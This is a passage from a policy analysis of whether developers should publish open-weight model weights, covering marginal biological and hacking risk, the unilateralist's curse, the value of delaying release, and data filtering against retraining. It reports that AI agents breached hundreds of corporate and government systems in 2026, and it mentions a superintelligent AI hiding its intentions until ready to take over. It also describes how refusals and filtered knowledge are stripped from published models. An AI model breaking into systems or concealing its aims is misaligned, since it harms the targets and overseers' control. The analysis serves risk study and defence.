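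A model can also add risk by making an existing capability cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a full run at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. The lower price might not affect a state's hackers, but it nearly doubles the number of attempts a criminal with a fixed budget can make.

No comparable estimate exists for biology. UK AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

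The closest substitute for a measured lead time in biology is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, a retrained version of the model roughly equalled o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The comparison covers only two models, both from OpenAI, and the questions tested knowledge, not laboratory success. Anyone who needs a lead time for biology today has to use estimates from other fields, which range from roughly two to seven months.

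### Small steps that compound

A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one can publish a long series of models without ever finding a significant marginal risk. Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% relative to the previous one. After ten releases, an attacker who started with a 1% chance has a chance of about 6.2% (1% × 1.2^10), and the chance that at least one of 14 such attackers succeeds has risen from 13% to 59%. The first release raised the group's chance by only about 2 percentage points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

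Ten releases would not take long, since Moonshot and Z.AI alone published at least seven open-weight models in 2026: Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro, and GLM-5, 5.2 and 5.3. Nobody has measured how much each of them would help with a biological attack, and 20% may be far too high. If each release raised the chance by 5%, ten would raise it by only about 63%. But a trial as small as Active Site's would not detect an increase of 5% or even 20%.

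Bengio and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, and so do Wallace and colleagues, who advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer could do this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers had at the end of 2024, and setting a limit on the total increase since then. The limit would apply to whoever is about to cross it, even if their own step is small. That will seem unfair to the tenth developer, who adds no more than the other nine did, but if each model were compared only with what was already available, nobody would ever reach the limit.

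### The most optimistic developer decides

If two developers are about to publish similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing, provided it counts the other's model as already available. Yet the two releases together may double every attacker's chance of success. Developers can avoid this problem by counting only models that people can already download, and treating forthcoming models as a reason the benefit of waiting may not last.

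Moonshot's policy on hacking shows how a release standard can depend on other companies. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that when the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is stricter than anything most developers of open-weight models have promised. But if the frontier includes closed models, it rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better hacking model. The policy would then let Moonshot publish a better one too, without the monitoring those companies apply to theirs.

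The unilateralist's curse affects even developers who all want to avoid harm. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg worked out its size by treating each party's judgment as an estimate with random error.

Suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that developers' estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic of the five will on average estimate a small net benefit, about 0.16 units, even if nobody is careless or ill-intentioned.

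Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each party raise its threshold for acting alone by enough to cancel the effect. In this example, each of the five developers would publish only if it estimated the benefit at more than about 0.8 units, instead of anything above zero. That would bring the group's chance of error back to 16%. A developer can also treat its rivals' restraint as evidence. If four companies have held back a similar model, the fifth should ask what they saw before it concludes that they were all too cautious.

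Judging releases by their marginal risk makes the curse worse. Once the most optimistic developer has published a model it should have withheld, the other four can correctly say that publishing their own adds little to what is already available.

### What withholding buys

If an equivalent model will soon be public anyway, withholding this one protects people only until then. The saving is the extra risk per year from having the model public, multiplied by the length of the delay:

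saving = (yearly risk with the release − yearly risk without it) × lead time

The middle estimate is 14 attempts in ten years, or 1.4 a year. If the model would raise each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, releasing it adds 0.014 expected successes a year. With a lead time of four months before an equivalent appears, withholding the weights prevents about 0.0047 expected successes, or about 4,700 expected deaths if a success would kill a million people. If no equivalent appeared for ten years, withholding the weights would prevent 0.14 expected successes, or 140,000 expected deaths, 30 times as many.

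So the argument for withholding is much weaker when rivals are close behind, but it still has some force. An expected 4,700 deaths would be a great deal of harm to accept for releasing a product four months earlier. The months of exposure that withholding prevents are also the first ones, when defenders have had the least time to prepare, so they are probably more dangerous than average.

The published lead times apply most directly to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI deciding whether to publish the weights of its best closed model. Moonshot, whose best model is an open one, should consider how long other developers of open-weight models would take to catch up. By Raschka's index, no other open-weight model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, 29 days after its release. Ergo was out by then but scored lower. A company with the leading open-weight model has more influence over what attackers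 can get than the gap between open and closed models suggests.

Lead time also depends partly on what developers do. Published weights help rivals build the next model, so withholding them may slow rivals a little. If every developer publishes early because it expects the others to, their releases will cause the short lead time they predicted. A developer's delay therefore achieves more if others delay too. If all developers delayed each new generation by four months, they would gain that time with every generation, whereas a single company acting alone may gain it only once.

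## Check whether the release can be undone or made safe beforehand

Delaying release by a few months protects people only because a developer can't take back published model weights that turn out to be dangerous. If it could, or if it could make the weights harmless before release, most of the case for waiting would disappear.

### What a developer can still do after publication

Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, repair it centrally or withdraw it, because all three depend on hosting it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" for this reason. The developer also can't trace a harmful use to the person responsible, so it may learn little even from a failed attack.

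The most obvious remaining measure is to delete the model from download sites. Existing copies survive, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal can still make a model much harder to get. Sites also struggle to find everything that breaks their rules. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, a large download site. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

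Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and quick deletion keeps half of the 14 attackers in the middle estimate from getting it. The chance that at least one succeeds would be about 19%, compared with 25% if the model had stayed up and 13% if the developer had never published it. Deletion would undo about half of the added risk. This estimate is probably generous, because someone prepared to do months of laboratory work is also prepared to look for a copy.

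Licences achieve less. A developer can forbid harmful uses and sue a company that ignores the terms, which may influence businesses that host the model for others. But Tse and colleagues report that these restrictions don't reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload the new version.

Liability has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and uses it to cause harm. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its legal provider, with a provider's duties. That could make companies more careful about what they build on open weights. Liability could also make developers more careful before publication, though no company could pay the damages for a million deaths.

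Investigators may be able to trace a modified model to the published one it came from, or find an identifying mark that the developer put in the weights. A determined person can defeat both methods, and they would mostly help after an attack. Developers can also look for abuse of a similar model that they host and infer what people are doing with the open one. This may reveal a problem, but it gives the developer no new way to fix it.

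After a model is released, cloud companies probably provide the strongest remaining check on its use. Running one of the largest models usually requires renting computing power, and a cloud company can verify customers' identities and close accounts. But it would have to know what its customers were running, and it has no control over a model small enough for a home computer.

### Training a model to resist modification

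Because recalling a published model works poorly, developers have tried to make models safe before they publish them. People can remove the safeguards in published weights, so the protection depends on how much time, money and skill this takes.

One approach is to give a finished model extra training designed to make later retraining fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it to restrict knowledge useful for weapons and to keep models refusing harmful requests. They reported that their method was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), other researchers later found that the method struggled against retraining and damaged the model's fluency and its abilities in unrelated subjects.

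Casper and colleagues write that inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.) *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this estimate. A developer's own tests of a resistant model are therefore poor evidence of its resistance, and outside teams should attack it before anyone relies on it.

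These methods probably fail because they start too late. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first phase, in which they process enormous amounts of text. Later training seems mostly to hide that knowledge, so it can be recovered unless the model never learned it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested this second approach by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in what the researchers left out of the training data.

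Software first searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. More than 90% of documents passed. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the rest, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reread the suspect documents in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless, so the filter removed only about 5% of that phase's documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

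The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they also removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

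They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant scientific text (about 300 million tokens), more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the rival method. This matters because businesses often retrain open-weight models and could accidentally remove a less durable safeguard.

The result is the most encouraging in this field, but it has limits. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage gains little from the model anyway. That is true of a simple factual question, but much less clearly true of a long project in which a model reads twenty papers and works out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues say nobody has tested how well a large model that lacks knowledge of a field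 can work from sources on complex, realistic tasks.

No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of attacks. Their models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that large might piece together the filtered knowledge from the remaining training data. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data of a commercial model, gpt-oss, was ineffective.

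Ten thousand steps is also not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to carry out a hundred could carry out thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. But this assumes the attacker already has suitable training material. The relatively harmless collection that O'Brien and colleagues used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and assembling a truly dangerous collection would probably take more expertise.

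Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is likely to stop an untrained loner, but not a state. It might slow a group like Aum Shinrikyo. It stops the loner only until someone better equipped publishes a version with the missing knowledge restored. That may take longer than publishing a version with refusals removed, since many ordinary users dislike refusals but few need a chatbot that is expert in dangerous viruses.

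### Follow-up studies in 2026

Two follow-ups examined whether filtering still works as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the most effective version filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents.

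Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in computing. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which partly addresses the worry about the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. However, even Rathi and Radford's largest model was smaller than those, and the trend may or may not continue for another thousandfold increase.

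In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the knowledge instead of discarding it. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters that stored virology, hacking, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules. A developer could remove the virology module, publish the rest, and let vetted laboratories use the complete model on the developer's own servers. This would be a compromise between open and closed release that requires only one training run.

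Roland and colleagues found that a model with a module removed resisted recovery of the missing ability about as well as one trained on filtered data. But they gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens of material, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they say a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover part of the ability. It is therefore still unknown how well the method would resist a serious attempt.

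Both approaches work only if developers can separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest. Casper and colleagues doubt this is possible for hacking, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Biology looks easier, because a model can be useful to almost everyone without knowing much about dangerous viruses.

### Viral data and biological design tools

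Developers of biological design tools already filter training data. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Its developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) report in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that the omission made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Another team then retrained Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of the worrying abilities. Nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was impossible to tell how much of the lost ability the retraining had restored.

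Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI and SecureBio, made the missing comparison for proteins by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and identify which parts of a folded protein touch.

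Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left them almost as good as before on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins (an uncertain figure, with a range of 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from the retrovirus family, and some other families hardly changed. Filtering can therefore work well on average and still have almost no effect on some virus families.

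Further training on the omitted families restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $100 of computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might be an obstacle for much larger models. But biological design tools are usually much smaller than leading chatbots. Most of the relevant protein data is also in public databases, so a shortage of training material, which might protect a filtered chatbot, would do little to protect these tools.

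Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. One result makes controls on data look promising. To become good at working with a particular virus family, the models mostly needed data from that family, and they did not pick up the skill from other families. The study measured skill with viral proteins, not ability to cause harm, and trained each model only once.

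Trained biologists would gain the most from a biological design tool, and they are also the people most able to retrain it on the data its developers left out. A developer deciding whether to publish such a tool should therefore test it after retraining it on that data, and should treat the filtering as a delay for people with less training.

### The value of waiting a year

If neither recall nor preparation is reliable, the developer has to decide under uncertainty and accept the result. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how it applies to irreversible decisions.

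Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years. With probability *q* the model proves dangerous, and if it is still available in the second year it then does harm worth 1,000. The units don't matter, only the ratio. Publishing now is worth

20 − 1,000*q*

The developer could instead wait a year, learn whether the model is dangerous and publish it only if it's safe. That gives up the first year's benefit but avoids the harm, so it is worth

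10 × (1 − *q*)

Waiting is better when 10 − 10*q* is more than 20 − 1,000*q*, or when *q* is more than 10/990 (about 1%). The last column of the table shows what publishing now would be worth if the developer could withdraw every copy in time.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait a year | Publish now, if recall were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | 9.95 | 19.95 |
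| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 1.5% | 5 | 9.85 | 19.85 |
| 2% | 0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 5% | −30 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

At 1.5%, publishing now has an expected value of 5, so a developer who compared it only with never publishing would go ahead, even though waiting is worth nearly twice as much. If a release could be recalled, publishing at once would always be best, which is why it often makes sense to launch a hosted model and repair it later.

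The example assumes that a year of testing shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is valuable only because of what the developer learns, so a year without serious testing just loses a year's benefit. If testing caught four dangerous models in five, with no false alarms, waiting would be best when *q* was between about 1.3% and 4.8%. Above that, the developer should keep the weights closed. If testing caught only half of the dangerous models, waiting would never be best, so the developer should publish at once when *q* is below 2% and keep the weights closed when it is higher.

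Trump and colleagues call the period between finishing a model and releasing it the "embargo window". They connect it with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that people can easily steer a technology while they know little about it but have little control by the time they know a lot. A developer that has finished a model but not published it is unusually well placed, because it can test the model itself and still change its mind about releasing it.

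Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own service and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging a release gives the developer some evidence from real use before the step it can't reverse, though people with the worst intentions may wait for the weights.

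### When releasing later is not a real option

A developer can release a model's files later but can never recall them once they are out, yet waiting can still prevent release in practice. Trump and colleagues warn that a pause can become a "moat" that protects a company from competitors. A developer that has spent a year earning money from a closed model may not want to give it away, whatever the tests find.

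In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a safe model stays closed even after the year's wait. Waiting is then worth half as much, and it is better than publishing now when *q* is above 1.5% instead of 1%. Even if waiting always meant never publishing, the threshold would rise only to 2%. So the tendency of delays to become permanent doesn't justify publishing a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, unless never publishing would do far more harm than losing the benefits in the example. It might, if it left power entrenched in a few hands, which is also hard to reverse.

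A model also loses value as it ages. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so a year-old model may attract few users. If the benefit in the second year were 2 instead of 10, the threshold would stay at about 1%, but the option to publish later would be worth less than 2. Waiting a year to publish a general chatbot is therefore close to not publishing it at all, and a shorter, staged release keeps more of the value.

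Trump and colleagues want the developer to write down at the start of a pause which tested ability caused it, what evidence would end it and who decides, so that it doesn't drag on. They also think a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to reduce the danger. Before any general release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to look for software flaws, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. Trump and colleagues think biology will need longer than the 30 days of early government access that a June 2026 White House order allows for models with hacking abilities.

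Publishing too early can also prevent later open releases. Özcan and colleagues argue that one serious misuse could turn the public against open-weight models and end them altogether. If so, the harm in the example should include the loss of every later release, which lowers the threshold for waiting.

Another objection is that irreversibility matters less because old models become unimportant. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in an exchange reproduced in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post of February 2026. He imagines a small laboratory publishing a model in 2028 as strong as the best of early 2027. He expects that governments would by then have far stronger AI, which could discover a terrorist group using the published model and limit the damage if an attack succeeded. His critic replies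 that this requires something close to worldwide surveillance within a couple of years, and that closed models aren't far enough ahead to provide it.

The critic seems right about the timing, given how short the lead times are. But a milder version of Kokotajlo's point still holds. Suppose that publishing a model adds 0.014 expected successful attacks in the first year, as in the earlier example, and that better defences halve the figure every year. The total over all future years is then 0.028, a fifth of the 0.14 expected over ten years if defences never improved.

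But the same assumption strengthens the case for waiting. Three-quarters of that smaller total falls in the first two years, so a developer who waited two years would avoid most of it. If defences improve faster, it matters less that nobody can recall the weights, and a short delay avoids a larger share of the total.

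## Judge whether defences and early warnings will be enough

How much a delay achieves depends on whether anyone can build defences before it ends. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction. It closes when people can affordably keep the damage to a tolerable level, or when technology regresses so far that the method stops working. If neither ever happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A developer who holds back a model until defences catch up is assuming that the vulnerability can close, and should be able to say roughly how and when.

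### Biological defences and how long they take

In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the measures would limit access to dangerous information and materials, look for signs of misuse and discourage people from attempting attacks. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. The table covers four of the main physical defences. Its times for screening, detection and clean air are rough guesses.

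| Defence | How it helps | Time needed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers refuse suspicious orders and customers | A year or two, since the software exists | Many large suppliers screen voluntarily |
| Early detection | Laboratories find a new disease while few people have it | Several years for a worldwide network | Many cities test sewage for known viruses, but few look for unknown ones |
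| Vaccines | People become immune | About 11 months for COVID-19 | 100 days is an international target |
| Clean indoor air | Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or kill airborne germs | Decades for most buildings | Uncommon outside hospitals and laboratories |

Screening is the only one of these that works before an attack. An attacker has to get through every stage, so halving the chance of success at any one stage halves the overall chance. If a model raised the chance of success for each of the 14 attackers from 1% to 2%, screening that stopped half of them would bring the average back to 1%. But an attacker only needs to find one supplier that doesn't screen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included rules on screening, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

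The other three defences work after an attack has begun, so their success depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose ten people are infected and the number doubles every three days. The disease would reach everyone alive in about three months, before even a 100-day vaccine was ready. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to 30 days, there would be only about a hundred cases after 100 days. Early detection also helps. With a three-day doubling time, an outbreak found 15 days sooner is 32 times smaller.

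*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that attackers with engineered diseases have the advantage, and that one attack could spread worldwide before anyone mounted an effective defence. The arithmetic supports this for an unprepared world, but much less for one that had stockpiled masks and improved its air quality. RAND treats preparedness as a form of deterrence. People who want mass death may not fear punishment, but they might still give up on a method they expect to fail. Asahara, for example, lost interest in biological weapons when they seemed not to work.

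### Why hacking is easier to defend against

When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its maker can often write a fix within days and send it to every user over the internet. Getting everyone to install it takes longer, since hospitals and power companies often run old systems that they can't easily switch off.

Defenders can also look for flaws before attackers do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a national government. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for partners, to head off a security crisis. Nobody can do quite the same for the human body, because after finding a weakness, defenders still have to make a vaccine and get it to people.

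Much of the defence against hacking therefore depends on getting organisations to take measures already available to them. The problem is worse in biology, because most of the equivalent measures have not been built yet.

### Who needs a model to defend themselves

Supporters of open release argue that wide access favours defenders. Almost every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, which makes too many for a company to vet one by one, and many would rather run a model on their own machines than show their weaknesses to an outsider. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a related case for "defensive AI", systems trained on normal activity to flag anything unusual, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs. It argues that export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy. The International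 Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise expects defence to look more like preventing fraud than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Amodei disagrees about biology, where he thinks an attack could be quick but a defence would take years. EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026) reports that he wrote again about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

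The number of defenders in biology seems to support Amodei's view. Vaccine makers, public health laboratories and DNA suppliers probably number in the thousands, and most are easy to identify, so a company could check who they are and give them all access to a closed model. Publishing the weights would give the model to few additional defenders but many possible attackers, whereas in hacking it would reach many more of both.

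But vetting can hold back useful research. Owens reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs, but that Anthropic does not offer this kind of ability for general use in its most capable model. Scientists without the company's approval cannot use it, and some of them might have been working on vaccines. That is a reason to make approval quick and easy for real laboratories, which a company can do without publishing the weights.

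### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that strong AI models could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such models out of people's hands indefinitely.

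Her reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A laptop with a good gaming chip can often do a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Governments can track the few clusters able to train the strongest models. But a model that helps a novice make a virus stays dangerous even when far better models exist, so governments would have to track more and more computers, and do so more and more intrusively. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect.

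Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between the strongest models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

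The buffer gets longer if companies delay open release or if researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier. So she favours some restriction, as long as its purpose is to gain time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread, as well as to slow its spread.

Toner's idea fits hacking better than biological threats. Current lead times are roughly two to seven months, which is long enough to fix a good deal of software. A four-month delay would cover only a ninth of a three-year disease-monitoring programme, and even less of the time needed to refit buildings. Toner writes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval, she would not much like humanity's chances.

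However, people can start preparing before the first dangerous model exists. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI that could help novices make known viruses had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping them. Well over a year later, RAND was still recommending many of the same defences. A developer's delay helps more if somebody uses the time to prepare, so a company that withholds a model for safety could reasonably spend some of its earnings from that model on screening or vaccines.

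### Alexander's case for waiting for a warning

Even if society doesn't prepare in advance, it might still react in time. In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that campaigners should not spend effort on banning open weights beforehand, because a small disaster will probably come before any large one and lead governments to act.

1. Governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one. He cites September 11, COVID-19 and the summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.
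2. Campaigners should therefore spend their limited influence on early action only where waiting for the first shock would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.
3. Misuse is different, because people who want to misuse AI are mostly incompetent. The usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, also don't spread from person to person.
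4. AI will double the effectiveness of these attackers before it multiplies it by a thousand. A doubling might mean that a campaign of anthrax letters kills two people instead of one.
5. As soon as somebody kills two people in this way, the government will panic and "ban everything".

He makes a similar case for hacking, predicting billions of dollars of damage, lawsuits and then a ban, unless defenders can cope. He admits that accepting these losses sounds callous, but thinks that campaigning for a ban now would fail and use up goodwill needed elsewhere. He also thinks the open-weight side has a point about freedom and deserves a chance to show that its defences work.

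Terrorism specialists partly support the third step. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the AI threats people fear remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically, with effects that build gradually. Gradual change would give governments more chances to notice the threat.

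But a strong model might make incompetent attackers competent. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, observes that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that practitioners who work against extremism now see the gap between motive and ability closing. So the third step describes attackers who have little help, and the argument holds only if they become more capable slowly enough for somebody to notice.

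### The chance that no small attack comes first

Alexander names the best objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold rise. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none happens in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

If attempts average one every two years and the rise takes two years, the expected number of attempts during the rise is one, and the chance of none is about 37%. The table gives this chance under other assumptions, including the earlier low and middle estimates of serious attempts (0.6 and 14 in ten years).

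| Rate of attempts | Rise takes six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate, 0.06 a year | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| One every two years | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Middle estimate, 1.4 a year | 50% | 25% | 6% |

On the middle estimate and a two-year rise, there is a 94% chance of at least one attempt, so Alexander looks nearly right. But an attempt isn't a warning unless somebody notices it. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents mentioned earlier killed anyone. If AI doubled that proportion to one in 21, the 2.8 attempts expected in two years would include about 0.13 deadly ones, and the chance of seeing no deadly attack would be about 88%. A warning is probably more likely than this suggests, because many of the 42 were not serious attempts to kill, and police may catch people before they release anything. An arrest could also alarm a government if investigators found that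 AI had helped. With an open-weight model, no company holds a record of the conversations, so investigators would have to find the evidence on the attacker's own computer.

Alexander replies that better tools will bring more attempts as well as deadlier ones. This is plausible, since people seem to attempt chemical attacks more often than biological ones, perhaps because chemical attacks are easier. But it is uncertain how many more attempts better tools would bring. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how smaller wars might affect terrorism as AI spreads, argues more confidently that such wars would raise terrorists' success rate than that they would raise the number of attempts. If the success rate rises first, there will be fewer attempts during the warning period than Alexander expects.

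A second problem is that making an attack twice as effective can mean different things. With a poison, it may well mean two deaths instead of one, but with a contagious disease, it more likely means that an attacker's chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. The other 98% of attempts fail, perhaps unnoticed, and the first success could be a pandemic. Bostrom's bio-doom scenario has no smaller successes for defenders to learn from.

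The chance of an early warning then depends on how often small, recognisable attacks happen compared with catastrophic ones. If small attacks happen ten times as often, the chance that one comes first is 10 in 11, or about 91%, and the chance that the first clear sign is the catastrophe is about 9%, whatever the overall rate of attacks. A warning would probably come first in a world with many clumsy poisoners and very few attackers working on contagious diseases, but it might not if a model mainly helped trained biologists.

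### Whether governments would act

Alexander's last fallback is that hacking alone will get people's attention. Hacking did attract a lot of attention in 2026. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and OpenAI said it would pause training its most advanced models. But these reactions came from companies, and the agents ran on models that the companies controlled, so the reactions are weak evidence of what governments would do after a crime committed with an open model.

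The government's response to the alarm over Mythos was less impressive. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described official review of new models as an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority, in which good relations with officials might count for as much as safety. A panicked government might well act quickly but restrict the wrong thing. Breaking Defense (2026) published a warning that a major AI-enabled attack could bring heavy-handed rules, including restrictions on distributing models, that help China more than they help safety.

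Some milder warnings have already come. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says that the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Juelich that they had started using AI years earlier. Boko Haram is among the deadliest terrorist groups in the world, but its use of AI has not led governments to ban anything. Amazon published Ergo's weights less than two weeks after the audit office's report. Two deaths from an unmistakably AI-assisted anthrax letter might cause more panic, as Alexander expects, because people fear biological attacks more than ordinary ones. But the evidence so far suggests that governments can receive quite a lot of bad news before they impose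 bans.

### What a late ban could still do

Even if a warning comes and governments respond, the delay between the warning and an effective ban matters a great deal. A thousandfold rise over two years is about ten doublings, or one every 2.4 months.

| Time from warning to ban | Attackers' effectiveness by then, compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times |
| 45 days | 3 times |
| Six months | 11 times |
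| One year | 64 times |

The second row is the time from the attacks of September 11, 2001, to the signing of the Patriot Act, which shows how fast a frightened legislature can act. But one country's law would not bind a developer elsewhere. Even a worldwide ban would leave models that had already been released in circulation because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, nobody can recall them. A ban would mostly keep the danger from growing. That might be enough if the warning came early, but if it came late, attackers would keep whatever capabilities the best published model gave them until defences improved.

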